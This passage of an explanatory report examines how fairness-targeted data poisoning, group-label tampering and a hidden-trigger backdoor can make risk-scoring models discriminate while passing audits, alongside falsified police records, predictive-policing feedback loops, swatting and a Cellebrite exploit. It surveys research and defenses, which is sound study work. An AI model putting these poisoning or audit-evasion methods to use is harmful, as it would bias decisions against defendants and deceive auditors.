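| 3 or more | 80 | 56 | 24 |

A cutoff of 3 misses 16 + 18 reoffenders and wrongly flags 24 people, for a total of 58 errors. A cutoff of 2 misses 16 and wrongly flags 22 + 24, for a total of 62, so the program picks 3. Neighborhood A has 800 people in the same proportions and also gets a cutoff of 3.

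An attacker now adds five invented people from B, each with two past arrests and a new arrest. On the poisoned data, a cutoff of 3 makes 63 errors in B while a cutoff of 2 still makes 62, so the program switches to 2. The effect on the 1,000 real people is:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 710 | 706 |
| Share flagged in A | 40% | 40% |
| Share flagged in B | 40% | 60% |
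| People in B with no new arrest whom the model wrongly flags | 21.8% | 41.8% |
| Share not flagged in B, divided by share not flagged in A | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point, but the model now wrongly flags nearly twice as many people in B, and the ratio drops well below four-fifths. If ℓ is 1 for each error against the attacker's labels and 0 otherwise, L rises from 200 to 240. The attack works because the false records were placed where the program's choice of cutoff was close. Five invented people with a new arrest but no past ones would have left the cutoff, and therefore L, unchanged.

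Real attacks usually need more false records, because two options are seldom so close. A real score may also leave out neighborhood and race, but this offers limited protection because other information, such as past arrests, can be closely related to both.

### What the attack did to the Broward records

Solans and colleagues considered attackers with two levels of knowledge. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has only similar data and uses a substitute model to calculate the false records.

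Both attacks made the model less fair and had a smaller effect on its accuracy. The poisoned model wrongly flagged more people in the disadvantaged group and missed more reoffenders in the advantaged group. An older attack designed only to reduce accuracy had much less effect on fairness, so an attacker who wants a model to discriminate has to choose the false records for that purpose.

The black-box attack became erratic once false records exceeded about 20 percent of the data. Accuracy then fell sharply in some cases, which a developer could easily notice. In a file the size of Broward County's, 20 percent would also mean inventing more than 1,200 people, so an attacker would probably want to stay well below that level.

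Solans and colleagues calculated the false records for logistic regression, which adds up weighted pieces of information. The same records also worked well against support vector machines and naive Bayes, two other common methods, but less well against decision trees and random forests, which sort people with a series of questions. One likely reason is that a false record can shift a logistic regression's weights for everyone, whereas in a tree it mainly affects people who give similar answers.

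*Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks*, a master's thesis (Ruiz Guinazu, 2026), repeated the attack on five data sets, including Broward County's, with poison equal to 1, 5 and 15 percent of the training data. The attack had no statistically significant effect on either the accuracy or the demographic parity of ordinary logistic regression. The test combined all five data sets, so it could have hidden an effect on one of them. Still, the attack seems less reliable against ordinary models than the 2020 results suggest. In the thesis, the attack did damage models that developers had trained to be fair.

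### Why models trained to be fair can be easier to poison

A developer can require the training program to keep the equalized odds gap below a chosen limit. The program then has to account for small groups that might otherwise have little effect on training. Chang and colleagues found that this gives each record from a small group more influence, which an attacker can exploit.

In the most restricted attack, the attacker could only choose which genuine records to add to the training data. A biased employee assembling that data could do the same. In a stronger version, the attacker could also reverse the recorded outcomes. The table shows the equalized odds gap on people outside the training data, averaged over 100 runs, when the number of added records was 10 percent of the number of clean ones.

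| Model | No attack | Attacker chooses genuine records | Attacker can also reverse outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Gap limited to 0.1 in training | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gap limited to 0.01 in training | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| No gap allowed in training | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The fairness limits worked well without an attack. When the training data was poisoned, the models with the strictest limits became the least fair. They still met those limits on the poisoned data, so a developer who checked only that data would not notice the problem.

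The most effective attack took most of its added records from the smallest subgroup, people in the smaller racial group who had a new arrest. This subgroup made up only about 7 percent of the 2,111 clean records, or roughly 150, so adding 211 records in total was enough to change what a typical member looked like. The ordinary model got nearly all the added records wrong without lowering its overall accuracy much. The added records had more effect on the fairness-trained models, which had to even out error rates between the groups. These models predicted the distorted smaller group badly, so they evened out the rates partly by making more mistakes about the larger group.

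The effects would probably not be the same size in real scores. Chang and colleagues first removed the 40 percent of records that were hardest to predict, which raised the accuracy of logistic regression from about 67 to 94 percent. This also shrank the vulnerable subgroup from roughly 16 percent of the records to 7 percent. They then added the removed records to the pool from which the attacker could choose, which gave the attacker a supply of genuine but atypical cases.

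*Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) used Broward data filtered in the same way and let the attacker choose how to divide the attack between accuracy and fairness. With the gap limited to 0.07 in training, the unpoisoned model was 94.9 percent accurate and had a gap of 0.086 on new people. An attacker who attacked only fairness, by choosing genuine records, cut accuracy to 83.3 percent and raised the gap to 0.164. One who attacked only accuracy cut it to 80 percent but reduced the gap to 0.061, making the model slightly fairer than the unpoisoned one.

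Small changes to the content of records were harder to notice. When the attacker could add records in which one yes-or-no entry was wrong, the gap rose to 0.215 while accuracy fell only to 90.4 percent. Someone who watched only the accuracy might think a change in the population had caused the drop.

### The case for fairness limits

When Van and colleagues limited demographic parity instead of equalized odds, however, a stricter limit still produced a fairer model under the attack that chose genuine records. At the strictest limit tested, 0.05, the attack raised the demographic parity gap only from 0.095 to 0.099. Under the same limit on equalized odds, it more than doubled the gap, from 0.082 to 0.185.

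A mathematical result also supports demographic parity. Konstantinov and Lampert had proved that for some data with groups of unequal size, any learning method of a standard type is highly vulnerable under several fairness requirements. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) responds by allowing *randomized* models, which sometimes decide partly by chance. It shows that with such models, demographic parity need only reduce accuracy in proportion to the share of malicious records. No method could do better in this respect, even without a fairness requirement.

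This result is good news for demographic parity, but it applies to the best achievable model, which a vendor's software may not find. Randomization alone doesn't protect equalized odds, since the fairness-trained models that Chang and colleagues attacked were already randomized. A defendant might also reasonably object to a risk rating that depended partly on chance.

In a thesis, Ruiz Guinazu compared two ways of enforcing demographic parity in logistic regression. One limits how closely group membership is related to a person's distance from the model's decision boundary. Under attack, models trained this way tended to become less fair while their accuracy stayed stable, which Ruiz Guinazu calls a "silent failure". The other applies the limit directly to the predicted probabilities. Models trained that way generally stayed fairer but lost accuracy, so ordinary monitoring would be more likely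 to catch the attack.

These results don't justify giving up fairness limits. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, the ordinary model had a gap of 0.21 before any attack, and the attacks added at most 0.07. The bias already in the data was therefore a bigger problem for that model than the poisoning. But a developer who adds a fairness limit needs to protect the training data more carefully and test the model on records that an attacker couldn't have reached.

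### Changing only the recorded group

An attacker can also defeat a fairness limit by changing which group people appear to belong to. Changhun Jo, Jy-yong Sohn and Kangwook Lee studied the minimum amount of corruption needed to defeat a fairness-trained model, in a paper that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarized. In one version of their attack, the attacker changes only people's recorded group.

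In the two-neighborhood example, the poisoned model flags 320 of 800 people in A (40 percent) and 120 of 200 in B (60 percent). A training program that enforced demographic parity would reject it. Suppose someone changes the recorded neighborhood of 57 flagged people from B to A. The data now show 377 of 857 people flagged in A and 63 of 143 in B, which is 44 percent in each, so the program accepts the biased model.

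When Ruiz Guinazu tested this kind of attack on five data sets, both fairness-trained models were most vulnerable when their fairness limits were tightest. Ordinary logistic regression, which has no fairness limit, was not significantly affected. The model would also appear fair in an audit that used the altered race or gender entries, so auditors need a separate source for this information, such as self-reports.

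### An attack on more kinds of model

Decision trees resisted the 2020 attack fairly well, but a newer method works against them. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, describe the Proportional Fairness Attack, which tries to make a model predict the outcome from group membership alone. They compared men and women in the Broward data, not racial groups. In their data, 55 percent of people had the favorable outcome, which appears to be no new arrest.

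The attacker trains a substitute model and looks for people whose predicted outcomes don't yet match their group. The attacker then adds copies of their records to the training data, with outcomes changed to match the group, so that members of the favored group always get the good outcome. The attacker retrains the substitute and repeats the process. Chan and Tong proved that, with enough false records of a suitable kind, a naive Bayes model's predictions will eventually depend on group alone.

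Earlier attacks slightly reduced the equalized odds gap of a decision tree trained on the Broward data, while the new attack increased it by 0.775. But in this test the new attack added as many false records as there were real ones, and the tree's accuracy fell by 31 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 28 points for logistic regression and 42 for naive Bayes.

Chan and Tong call the effect on accuracy "minimal", but these figures don't support that. Ordinary logistic regression is right about two-thirds of the time on the Broward data, so a loss of 28 points would make it less accurate than a coin toss. A method that predicts from the most similar past cases lost only 4 points of accuracy while its gap grew by 0.16, but that attack also doubled the number of records. The experiments show that tree models can be poisoned too, but not that anyone could poison one this severely without being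 noticed. Chan and Tong did not test models trained for fairness.

### Finding the poison

Developers can clean training data by removing records that look unusual, but ordinary cleaning methods often miss this kind of poison. In *Towards Fair Classification Against Poisoning Attacks* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues tested two such methods on a model that predicted income from American census data and was supposed to treat men and women equally. The poison equaled 10 percent of the training data. In one version of the attack, accuracy fell from 81.1 to 76.8 percent when the model had no defense. SEVER, a method that looks for records with an unusual influence on training, helped little, and accuracy still fell to 77.3 percent. A method that removes records far from their nearest neighbors lowered accuracy further, to 65.5 percent.

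The false records went undetected because they looked normal among all people with the same outcome. A false record of a high-earning woman might resemble those of high earners in general but be unusual among high-earning women. Xu and colleagues therefore search for outliers separately within each combination of group and outcome. Their method removes a suspicious batch, retrains the model, and checks whether the model is now more accurate and fairer on clean data. It performed better than the other defenses they tested on both the census and Broward data.

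This defense needs a set of records that the developer knows to be clean. A police force could keep one by checking a random sample of cases against court files and storing the results where the people who prepare the training data can't change them. Even without the new method, a developer could use this sample to compare error rates between groups after each retraining. In the example of the two neighborhoods, that comparison would reveal the attack.

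If several police forces train a model together, one of them could poison it for the others. *Fairis* (2026) proposes a way of combining participants' contributions that limits how much unfairness any one of them can introduce. It cites an earlier attack on shared training that increased the disparity between groups by up to 90 percent, and reports that an existing fairness method did not contain the attack.

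An outside auditor may have to rely on answers from a vendor that wants to hide unfairness in its model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) tested an auditing method on a model built from the COMPAS data while an adversary corrupted some of the answers. The error in the method's estimate of unfairness rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. Another method, which tries to reconstruct the whole model, was exact without interference, but its error rose to 0.074 under attack, and the adversary concealed unfairness in a fifth of the runs.

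Software that explains individual predictions is a weaker check. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, researchers working with COMPAS data fooled two popular explanation tools into making a discriminatory model look fair.

Tests can also miss a backdoor that discriminates only when a hidden signal is present. *Anchoring Bias* (2026) describes one for models that work with both pictures and text. The model treats groups about equally on normal inputs, but when the signal appears it becomes less accurate for one chosen group. Nobody has reported such a backdoor in a risk score.

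### What an attacker would need

The main obstacle for an attacker is access to the training data. An outsider can't normally add people to a county's arrest records, and one who broke in might prefer to steal the data or delete a case. Insiders have much easier access. Solans and colleagues give the example of a developer who selects training records in a discriminatory way. Experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that selection alone may be enough to make the score discriminate, in which case an investigator would find an odd selection of records but no false ones.

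Timing is another obstacle, because poisoned data has no effect until someone trains a model on it. Some risk scores are fixed checklists, and vendors may leave others unchanged for years. An attacker therefore has few opportunities, but a successful attack could affect people for years. The best opportunity might come when a vendor adapts a score to a new county, since a few hundred false records have more effect in a small local dataset than in a national one.

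Poisoning is also an inefficient way to harm one particular person, even though it can take only a few changes to the training data. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), relabeling two training images out of thousands was enough to make a model misread one handwritten digit as a 4. But an attacker who can change a risk score's training data could raise a defendant's score more simply by adding an arrest to the defendant's own file.

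*Everyone's a little bit racist* (October 2026) describes a new kind of attack that exploits biases already present in a finished model, without access to its training data or internal weights. This weakens the objection that an attacker needs access to the training data. Removing tampered data from the training set wouldn't stop the attack, because the attacker hasn't added any. Developers therefore have a security reason to reduce the model's existing biases, since doing so might stop it.

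No one is publicly known to have poisoned a police or court risk score to make it discriminate. Proving such an attack would be difficult, because a score can be biased without one. Even without poisoning, the ordinary logistic regression in Ruiz Guinazu's tests had a demographic parity gap of 24 percentage points between Black and white defendants on the Broward data.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reporting that accidental record-keeping errors in risk assessments contributed to denials of parole for people who had made substantial progress. The paper examines RisCanvi, a score that prisons in Catalonia use before releasing people. In several reported cases, staff lowered a high score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still cited the original score to oppose release. A poisoned score could cause similar harm even after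 a human reviewer had rejected it.

Police officers can influence a risk score without access to the vendor's computers, because the arrests they record are the outcomes the model learns from.

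## Falsified police records and the predictions built on them

Officers routinely add to police databases through interview cards, tickets and arrest reports, so they can enter false information without hacking anything. In Los Angeles, prosecutors accused six officers of falsifying interview cards that fed a gang database. In Connecticut, auditors found tens of thousands of errors in state police ticket records, and investigators later attributed most of them to carelessness. False records do more damage when software uses them to plan patrols, because officers on those patrols then create more records in the same places.

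### How an interview card made someone a gang member

CalGang is a database of suspected gang members that police agencies across California share. In 2018, Los Angeles officers filled in a field interview card after many stops, even if they arrested nobody, and the card had spaces for a gang and a nickname. According to a 2023 appeal court opinion by Justice Gregory Weingart, a watch commander passed the gang cards to a specialist unit, which could enter a person in CalGang if he met two of eight criteria. Two of the criteria were that he had admitted to being a gang member and that officers had seen him in a gang area, so a false admission and a stop in such an area were enough to put him in the database.

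In July 2018, two officers stopped a car without plates at a convenience store in Watts. They asked a passenger about his blue bandana, and he said it covered staples from a head injury. One officer later wrote that the man had admitted to belonging to a Crips gang, though the body camera recorded no such statement. The officer testified that wearing a blue bandana in that place was an admission. The passenger and a friend who had been in the front seat both received letters saying they were in CalGang, California's gang database, although investigators never found a field interview card for the friend.

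Officers had a reason to produce such cards because supervisors used them to measure productivity and valued most those that named gang members. The elite Metropolitan Division made up about 4 percent of the force but filled in more than 20 percent of its cards over 18 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD officer pleads no contest to falsely identifying people as gang members* (2024).

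One officer testified that many of his colleagues consulted CalGang while filling in new cards, so an error might also be repeated on several cards. A detective who found four cards naming a man as a gang member might take them for four separate observations, even if three were copies.

The scheme came to light because California law requires police to notify people they add to the database. In 2019 a mother in Van Nuys received a letter about her son and complained at a police station, where a supervisor checked the body camera video and found the officer's account inaccurate. Drivers on a plate reader's hot list are not notified by letter that they are on it.

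### Six officers charged, one convicted

In July 2020 prosecutors charged Braxton Shaw with falsifying 43 cards, Michael Coblentz with falsifying seven and Nicolas Martinez with falsifying two, according to *Three LAPD Officers Charged With Conspiracy, Falsifying Information* (Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, 2020). Prosecutors said that in some cases the video showed the officers had never asked about gangs, and that in others the person had denied belonging to one. Prosecutors charged three more officers that October.

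The state responded to the first charges within days by blocking access to every CalGang record that the Los Angeles police had entered. Those records were nearly a quarter of the roughly 78,000 in the system, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Becerra Restricts Access to LAPD-Generated CalGang Records* (2020). In December a judge dismissed 15 criminal cases involving the accused officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses 15 cases involving LAPD officers implicated in gang-framing scandal* (2020). Nine were felony cases in which the defendants already had convictions.

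The prosecutions then largely collapsed. In February 2022 a judge dismissed the charges against the second group of officers because the department had never defined "admitted". Supervisors had encouraged officers to use tattoos, social media and their own experience, and the judge placed the blame "higher up in the command structure". Prosecutors dropped the cases against Coblentz and Martinez that April. They also declined to charge 25 other officers, 19 of whom had been present when colleagues allegedly gave false information but hadn't known about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cases against LAPD officers accused of making false gang claims fall apart* (2022).

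The judge had also declared the three officers in the second group factually innocent, but the appeal court reversed that finding. Weingart accepted that a person can admit something without words, for example by pointing to a tattoo. But the other Metropolitan Division officers at these stops had testified that they would write "admitted" only if the person had somehow acknowledged ties to a gang, and none of the three people had. The appeal court did not say that the charges should have gone to trial.

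Only Shaw was convicted. In July 2024 he pleaded no contest to six counts of filing a false report, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. His lawyer had argued that he relied on information from other officers. Shaw gave up his police certification and received two years' probation and 250 hours of community service, MyNewsLA reported.

The courts established that six reports were false, but the state stopped using about 19,000 records, many of which may have been accurate, because it could no longer tell which ones to trust. An attacker could similarly put a police database out of use with a few forged records that were later proven false.

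The Los Angeles police no longer use CalGang, but other agencies do. The database held 9,948 records in September 2025 and still uses interview cards as a source, according to the California Department of Justice. Hispanic people account for 71 percent of the entries and Black people for 21 percent, so false entries would probably harm mostly people in these two groups.

### Connecticut's mismatched tickets

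Connecticut police record the race of each driver they stop so that analysts can look for racial profiling. In 2023, auditors compared the state police's entries with the tickets in the court system. *Governor Lamont Commissions Independent Review of Falsified Reporting of Traffic Records* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2023) reports that they found at least 26,000 entries without a matching ticket from 2014 to 2021, or 3.2 percent, which might describe stops that never took place. They also found at least 16,000 tickets without a matching entry from 2015 to 2021, or 2.4 percent, which were missing from the profiling statistics. The errors became less common each year, but some troopers continued to have many.

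The governor hired a law firm to find out whether the troopers had lied. Its team, led by the former federal prosecutor Deirdre Daly, reported in February 2024 that most of the inaccurate data came from data-entry mistakes and other mishaps, according to Newsday (2024). The investigators referred seven officers to internal affairs and found that another 74 were "not likely" to have committed misconduct. They found no evidence that any trooper had tried to distort the racial statistics. This does not rule out that some troopers invented tickets to look busy, without caring how that affected the statistics.

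The ACLU of Connecticut, a civil liberties group, disputed the inquiry's conclusions. It asked why the errors were not spread evenly across the state police's 12 troops if everyone had the same training and software. It also noted that the surplus tickets tended to name white drivers, while the missing ones tended to involve Black and brown drivers. The first objection is fairly weak because careless habits can spread within a troop as easily as dishonest ones. The racial pattern is harder to explain as random error, though it does not prove intent.

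The statistics are wrong either way. Suppose troopers issue 1,000 tickets, 300 of them to Black or Hispanic drivers. At roughly the audit's rates, 24 of those 300 would be missing from the data and 32 false tickets for white drivers would be added, so the recorded share of Black and Hispanic drivers would fall from 30 to 27.4 percent. This is close to a worst case for the state as a whole, since not every error went in that direction. But the errors were concentrated among certain troopers, so the distortion in one troop's figures could be much larger. A supervisor would use those figures to spot a trooper who stops too many Black drivers.

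### How a crime forecast learns from records

LASER, a prediction program that the Los Angeles police ended in 2019, gave people points for factors such as gang membership and recent contacts with officers, and officers then watched those with high totals. A false interview card could have raised a person's total, although nobody has shown that any of the disputed cards did.

Place-based forecasts use records of crimes instead. PredPol, for years the best-known product, borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for an area's crime rate, which in words is:

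expected crimes per day = μ + the sum, over all past incidents there, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the incident)

Here μ is the area's background crime rate, θ is the number of further crimes each incident is expected to set off, and ω determines how fast the effect fades. If θ is 0.5 and ω is 0.1, one invented burglary adds 0.05 expected crimes a day at first and about half as much after a week. The software also estimates μ from the recorded incidents, so a false report can raise that estimate too.

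The formula contains no information about unrecorded crimes. Ensign and colleagues distinguish *reported* incidents, which residents call in to the police, from *discovered* incidents, which officers come across on patrol. Discovered incidents depend on where the software sent the officers.

### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Ensign and colleagues study this dependence with a standard urn model from probability theory. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and a single patrol officer goes to the district of that color. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

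Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 20 percent of visits to either district. Each district has 50 genuine records, and then someone adds 25 false ones for A. All later records are genuine. The table compares the average results with those of a police force that ignores the records and divides its patrols equally.

| New records | A and B, patrols follow the records | A's share | A and B, patrols divided equally | A's share |
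|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 and 50 | 60% | 75 and 50 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 675 and 450 | 60% | 575 and 550 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 6,075 and 4,050 | 60% | 5,075 and 5,050 | 50% |

If the officer patrols the districts equally, the 25 false records soon make almost no difference. If patrols follow the records, district A's lead grows from 25 recorded crimes to 2,025, and the officer keeps spending 60 percent of the time there. A police chief would see more and more recorded crime in A and conclude that the forecast had been right, even though the officer found crime on the same fraction of visits to each district.

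The 60 percent is an average over many possible histories. In any one history, A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose two parameters are the starting numbers of records. With 75 and 50 records, the share ends up between about 51 and 68 percent in 19 cases out of 20. The result doesn't depend on the true crime rate, so the police could run the system forever without learning that the districts are equally safe.

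### When one district has slightly more crime

One neighborhood ends up with all the patrols only if the crime rates differ. If the officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, a fair division would give A 47.6 percent of the patrols. In the urn model, A's share eventually falls to zero. A visit to B is slightly more likely to add a ball than a visit to A, each added ball makes another visit to B more likely, and nothing stops this process at the fair division.

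But "eventually" can be a very long time. If each district starts with 50 records, a typical run of this urn would need more than a trillion records before A's share fell to 10 percent. The mathematical result is correct, but on its own it is of little use for predicting what happens in a real city with two similar districts. The effects come faster when crime differs more between districts or when old records are deleted, as they commonly are in forecasting software. If a district's last record is deleted, the officer never returns there to discover a new one.

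Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California, in which each record had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. They took the number of past incidents from police files and estimated actual drug use from public health surveys. The area with the most records started with 609 and had an estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day, while the second started with 379 and had an estimated 2.82. A fair division would have sent 56.7 percent of the patrols to the first area, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there.

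Reports from residents weaken the loop because people can call from a district that has no patrols. When discovered and reported incidents counted equally, the simulated patrols came closer to the fair division but still missed it. This is relevant to PredPol, whose developers said they left out drug crimes and relied mainly on offenses such as burglary, which victims usually report. A randomized trial in Los Angeles, run partly by those developers, found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days with the software's forecasts and days with human analysts' maps. But arrests from both kinds of day went into the same police records, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting bias that builds up slowly.

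### The correction and what it can't fix

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discovered incidents before entering the rest into the software. The more often officers visit a district, the larger the share of its incidents the police would discard. With two districts, the chance of keeping an incident from one equals the share of patrols that went to the other.

In the example with equal crime, the police patrol for 1,000 days, visiting A 600 times and discovering 120 crimes there, and visiting B 400 times and discovering 80. They keep 40 percent of the incidents discovered in A and 60 percent of those discovered in B, which leaves 48 from each. The new data then shows the districts as equal, and the 25 false records gradually lose their influence. The police don't need to discard any reported incidents, since those don't depend on patrols.

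A police force could apply the filter without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues ran 300 year-long simulations of PredPol. Without the filter, its forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right division. With the filter, they stayed around that division but were still noisy. One drawback is that the filter discards data, including 104 of the 200 genuine discoveries in the example.

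The correction assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. If residents of one district distrust the police and call less often, or officers search people more aggressively there, the filtered data is still wrong. The filter also can't detect invented incidents. If an officer in A keeps adding one for every four real ones, A's apparent rate rises from 20 to 25 percent, and the corrected system settles on sending 56 percent of patrols there instead of half. This skew is smaller than the runaway skew the uncorrected urn would produce, but it lasts as long as the officer keeps lying. Only a comparison with other evidence, such as the body camera video in Los Angeles or the court tickets in Connecticut, would expose the false entries.

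Optimizing the false records, as in the poisoning experiments on risk scores, could make such an attack more efficient, but an officer who falsifies records to meet a quota can start the feedback loop without calculating which ones would have the most effect.

### Where police still use forecasts

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing the cost. Two months later Santa Cruz, the California city where PredPol had started, banned predictive policing. PredPol, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, the maker of the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, took over some of its staff and technology. SoundThinking had its own patrol-planning software, so this kind of forecasting continued in the United States.

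British police use predictive policing widely. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that 32 forces had used forecasts of where crime will happen and 11 had used predictions about individuals. That August, the British government announced £4 million for an AI crime map, which it wants working across England and Wales by 2030. The European Union has banned some predictions about individuals but not forecasts of where crime will happen.

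### False emergency calls

People outside the police can also add a false event to police records by reporting a crime that isn't happening. *Swatting* means making a hoax call about a violent emergency so that armed officers, often a SWAT team, rush to a chosen address. In December 2017 a man in Los Angeles told police in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage. The call followed a quarrel between players of an online game. Andrew Finch, who lived at the address and had nothing to do with the quarrel, came to the door, and an officer shot him dead. A federal court sentenced the caller to 20 years in prison.

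In a 2026 notice, the FBI warned that swatting callers, who once mostly targeted people they disliked, are increasingly choosing schools, hospitals and government buildings. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) describes a survey of emergency call centers that ended in January. Of 766 respondents, 641 (84 percent) had handled at least one swatting call in the previous year, 68 had handled more than ten, and 60 couldn't say because they did not track such calls. Participation was voluntary, and centers with a swatting problem may have been more likely to answer, so the survey could overstate how common the calls are.

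Swatters can make their calls appear to come from the victim's own number, and some play recorded gunfire in the background. Respondents also reported 262 encounters with AI-generated voices, which they recognized by a robotic tone or odd phrasing, so they would have missed any that sounded convincingly human. Groups on encrypted messaging services sell hoaxes for an average of $50 to $75, so buyers don't have to make the calls themselves.

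Dispatchers have little time to check a report, because people could die if they ignore a real shooting. The FBI lists warning signs, such as a single call about an event that many people should have witnessed, or a caller who stays calm and can't answer detailed questions. Officers who know these signs can approach the house more carefully.

A hoax call can also remain in police records. A forecast can exclude it if officers mark it as false, but if a busy department leaves it listed as a shooting, the software will count it as one. The correction for feedback will not filter it out, because the report came from a caller and not from a patrol.

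## Tampering with digital evidence: phones, body cameras and AI-written reports

Much of the evidence in a criminal case now passes through software before a jury sees it. Detectives copy messages from seized phones, officers record arrests with body cameras, and some departments use AI to draft reports from the audio of those recordings. Researchers have shown how an attacker could alter the data copied from phones and the body camera footage. AI-drafted reports have a different weakness, because anything said near the microphone can end up in them.

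### Why phone-copying tools are exposed

More than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies, including those in 49 of the 50 largest cities, have tools for copying phones, according to *I Have a Lot to Say About Signal's Cellebrite Hack* (Pfefferkorn, 2021). The best-known maker is Cellebrite, an Israeli company. Its program UFED copies a phone's data to a Windows computer, and another, Physical Analyzer, reads the copied files and displays them as searchable messages, photographs and contacts. The police must physically have the phone, and it must be unlocked for the kind of copying discussed here.

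These programs have to open files that a suspect may have prepared. An examiner can't skip those files, as an office worker might skip an attachment from a stranger, because they may be the evidence. Each app also stores its data in its own format, so the software needs code to read many formats, and any of that code may contain a mistake.

A file usually describes its own layout, such as the size of each part. A typical mistake is to write a program that relies on this description without checking it. If the description is false, the program may copy too much data into a small space in memory and overwrite whatever lies next to it. An attacker who arranges that data carefully can make the computer run it as a program.

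### Signal's demonstration

In April 2021 Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, published *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective*. His team had obtained a Cellebrite kit and found that its software lacked standard defenses against such exploits. The software included video-handling components built in 2012, and Cellebrite had applied none of the more than 100 security updates released since then.

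The team found that a specially made file in any app on a phone could run any code on the examiner's computer once Cellebrite's software scanned it. In Signal's video, the file only displayed a message. But Marlinspike wrote that a real attack could add or remove texts, photographs or contacts in the report on that phone, and in every past and future report on the same computer, "with no detectable timestamp changes or checksum failures".

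A checksum is a number calculated from a file's contents. If someone later changes the file, a new calculation no longer matches the recorded checksum. This exposes tampering by someone who can change the file but not the recorded checksum. But code running on the examiner's own computer could change both, or alter the data before the software calculates the checksum.

Such a file might therefore harm someone with no connection to the attacker. A drug dealer who expected arrest could keep one on his phone to cast doubt on the evidence against him, and the same file could also add threatening messages to the report on a stranger whose phone the police had copied a month earlier.

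Signal had a motive to embarrass Cellebrite, which had recently announced that its software could display Signal messages. Signal published no technical details of the flaw and offered to share them with Cellebrite only if Cellebrite revealed the flaws it uses to get into phones. Marlinspike also hinted that Signal would start placing unexplained files on some users' phones. Pfefferkorn, a lawyer at Stanford who had done consulting work for Signal, thought this was a bluff, because deliberately spoiling police evidence is a crime and users could have been blamed for it.

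### Cellebrite's fix

Within days Cellebrite released new versions of both programs "to address a recently identified security vulnerability", according to a customer notice quoted by 9to5Mac. It also limited which of its products could perform one type of iPhone extraction. A customer told Vice that this looked like an attempt to give attackers fewer openings rather than a real fix.

In *Our Mission Remains Clear*, Cellebrite called the change a "minor update" issued within hours. It wrote that Signal had shown the problem in a "sterile environment" without the usual safeguards, and that its customers' evidence was "forensically sound". The company told customers it had found no case of anyone using the flaw in practice, but Pfefferkorn notes that it didn't explain how it had checked. An attack that leaves no changed timestamps or failed checksums would be hard to find by reviewing old reports.

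Cellebrite had an earlier security failure in 2017, when a hacker took 900 gigabytes of its data, including customers' logins and what appeared to be evidence files from seized phones.

### What the courts did

A defense lawyer soon cited Signal's post in asking for a new trial in a West Virginia case so that the defense could examine the Cellebrite device and its report, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer seeks new trial based on alleged cybersecurity flaws in phone-cracking product*. Pfefferkorn predicted that such requests would fail unless the defense had evidence that someone had altered the data in their case. Defendants would have difficulty getting that evidence because it would be on a police computer. She thought lawyers had a better chance of getting access to the machine in cases that had not yet gone to trial.

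Two later appeal rulings made it easy for prosecutors to use these reports, though neither dealt with the flaw Signal reported. In *USA v. Williams* (2023), the Fifth Circuit held that a police investigator could present data from a Cellebrite extraction without qualifying as an expert, provided ordinary jurors could understand the data. The investigator had compared some of the reports with the phones, which is a useful check against tampering.

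The other case, *United States v. Adamu* (2025), involved a charter jet owner and his co-pilot, who were convicted of conspiring to smuggle cocaine. A technician in Croatia had copied their phones but did not testify. One of the men argued that the prosecution's analyst had not ruled out software glitches or operator error. The Second Circuit replied that a jury may still see the evidence and consider such doubts when deciding how much weight to give it. The court also held that the men had no right to question the technician, because the phone reports were "raw, machine-created data" and not anyone's statement.

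The analyst in that case had matched the phones' identity numbers to the report and compared the size of the copies. Those checks help show that the data came from the right phones, but they would not necessarily reveal an altered message, since someone can replace a few words without changing the identity numbers or the file size.

Pfefferkorn describes a better test, which is to copy the phone again with another company's tool and compare the results. A file designed to exploit Cellebrite's mistake would probably not work on software with different code. Investigators can also look for the same messages on the other person's phone, or obtain cloud backups and phone company records. But Signal keeps almost no user data, so its messages usually exist only on the senders' and recipients' phones.

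A second extraction requires the original phone. In 2021 prosecutors refused to return the phone of Freddie Klein, a defendant in the January 6 Capitol riot case, unless he agreed that their copy was accurate and made by reliable methods. emptywheel's *The Cellebrite Wars* reports that the government generally asked this of defendants who wanted their devices back. Klein's lawyers wanted to examine the phone themselves. A defendant who signs such an agreement gives up an argument about tampering before learning whether any occurred. Once the police have returned or destroyed a phone, the only version left may be an old report that malicious code has altered.

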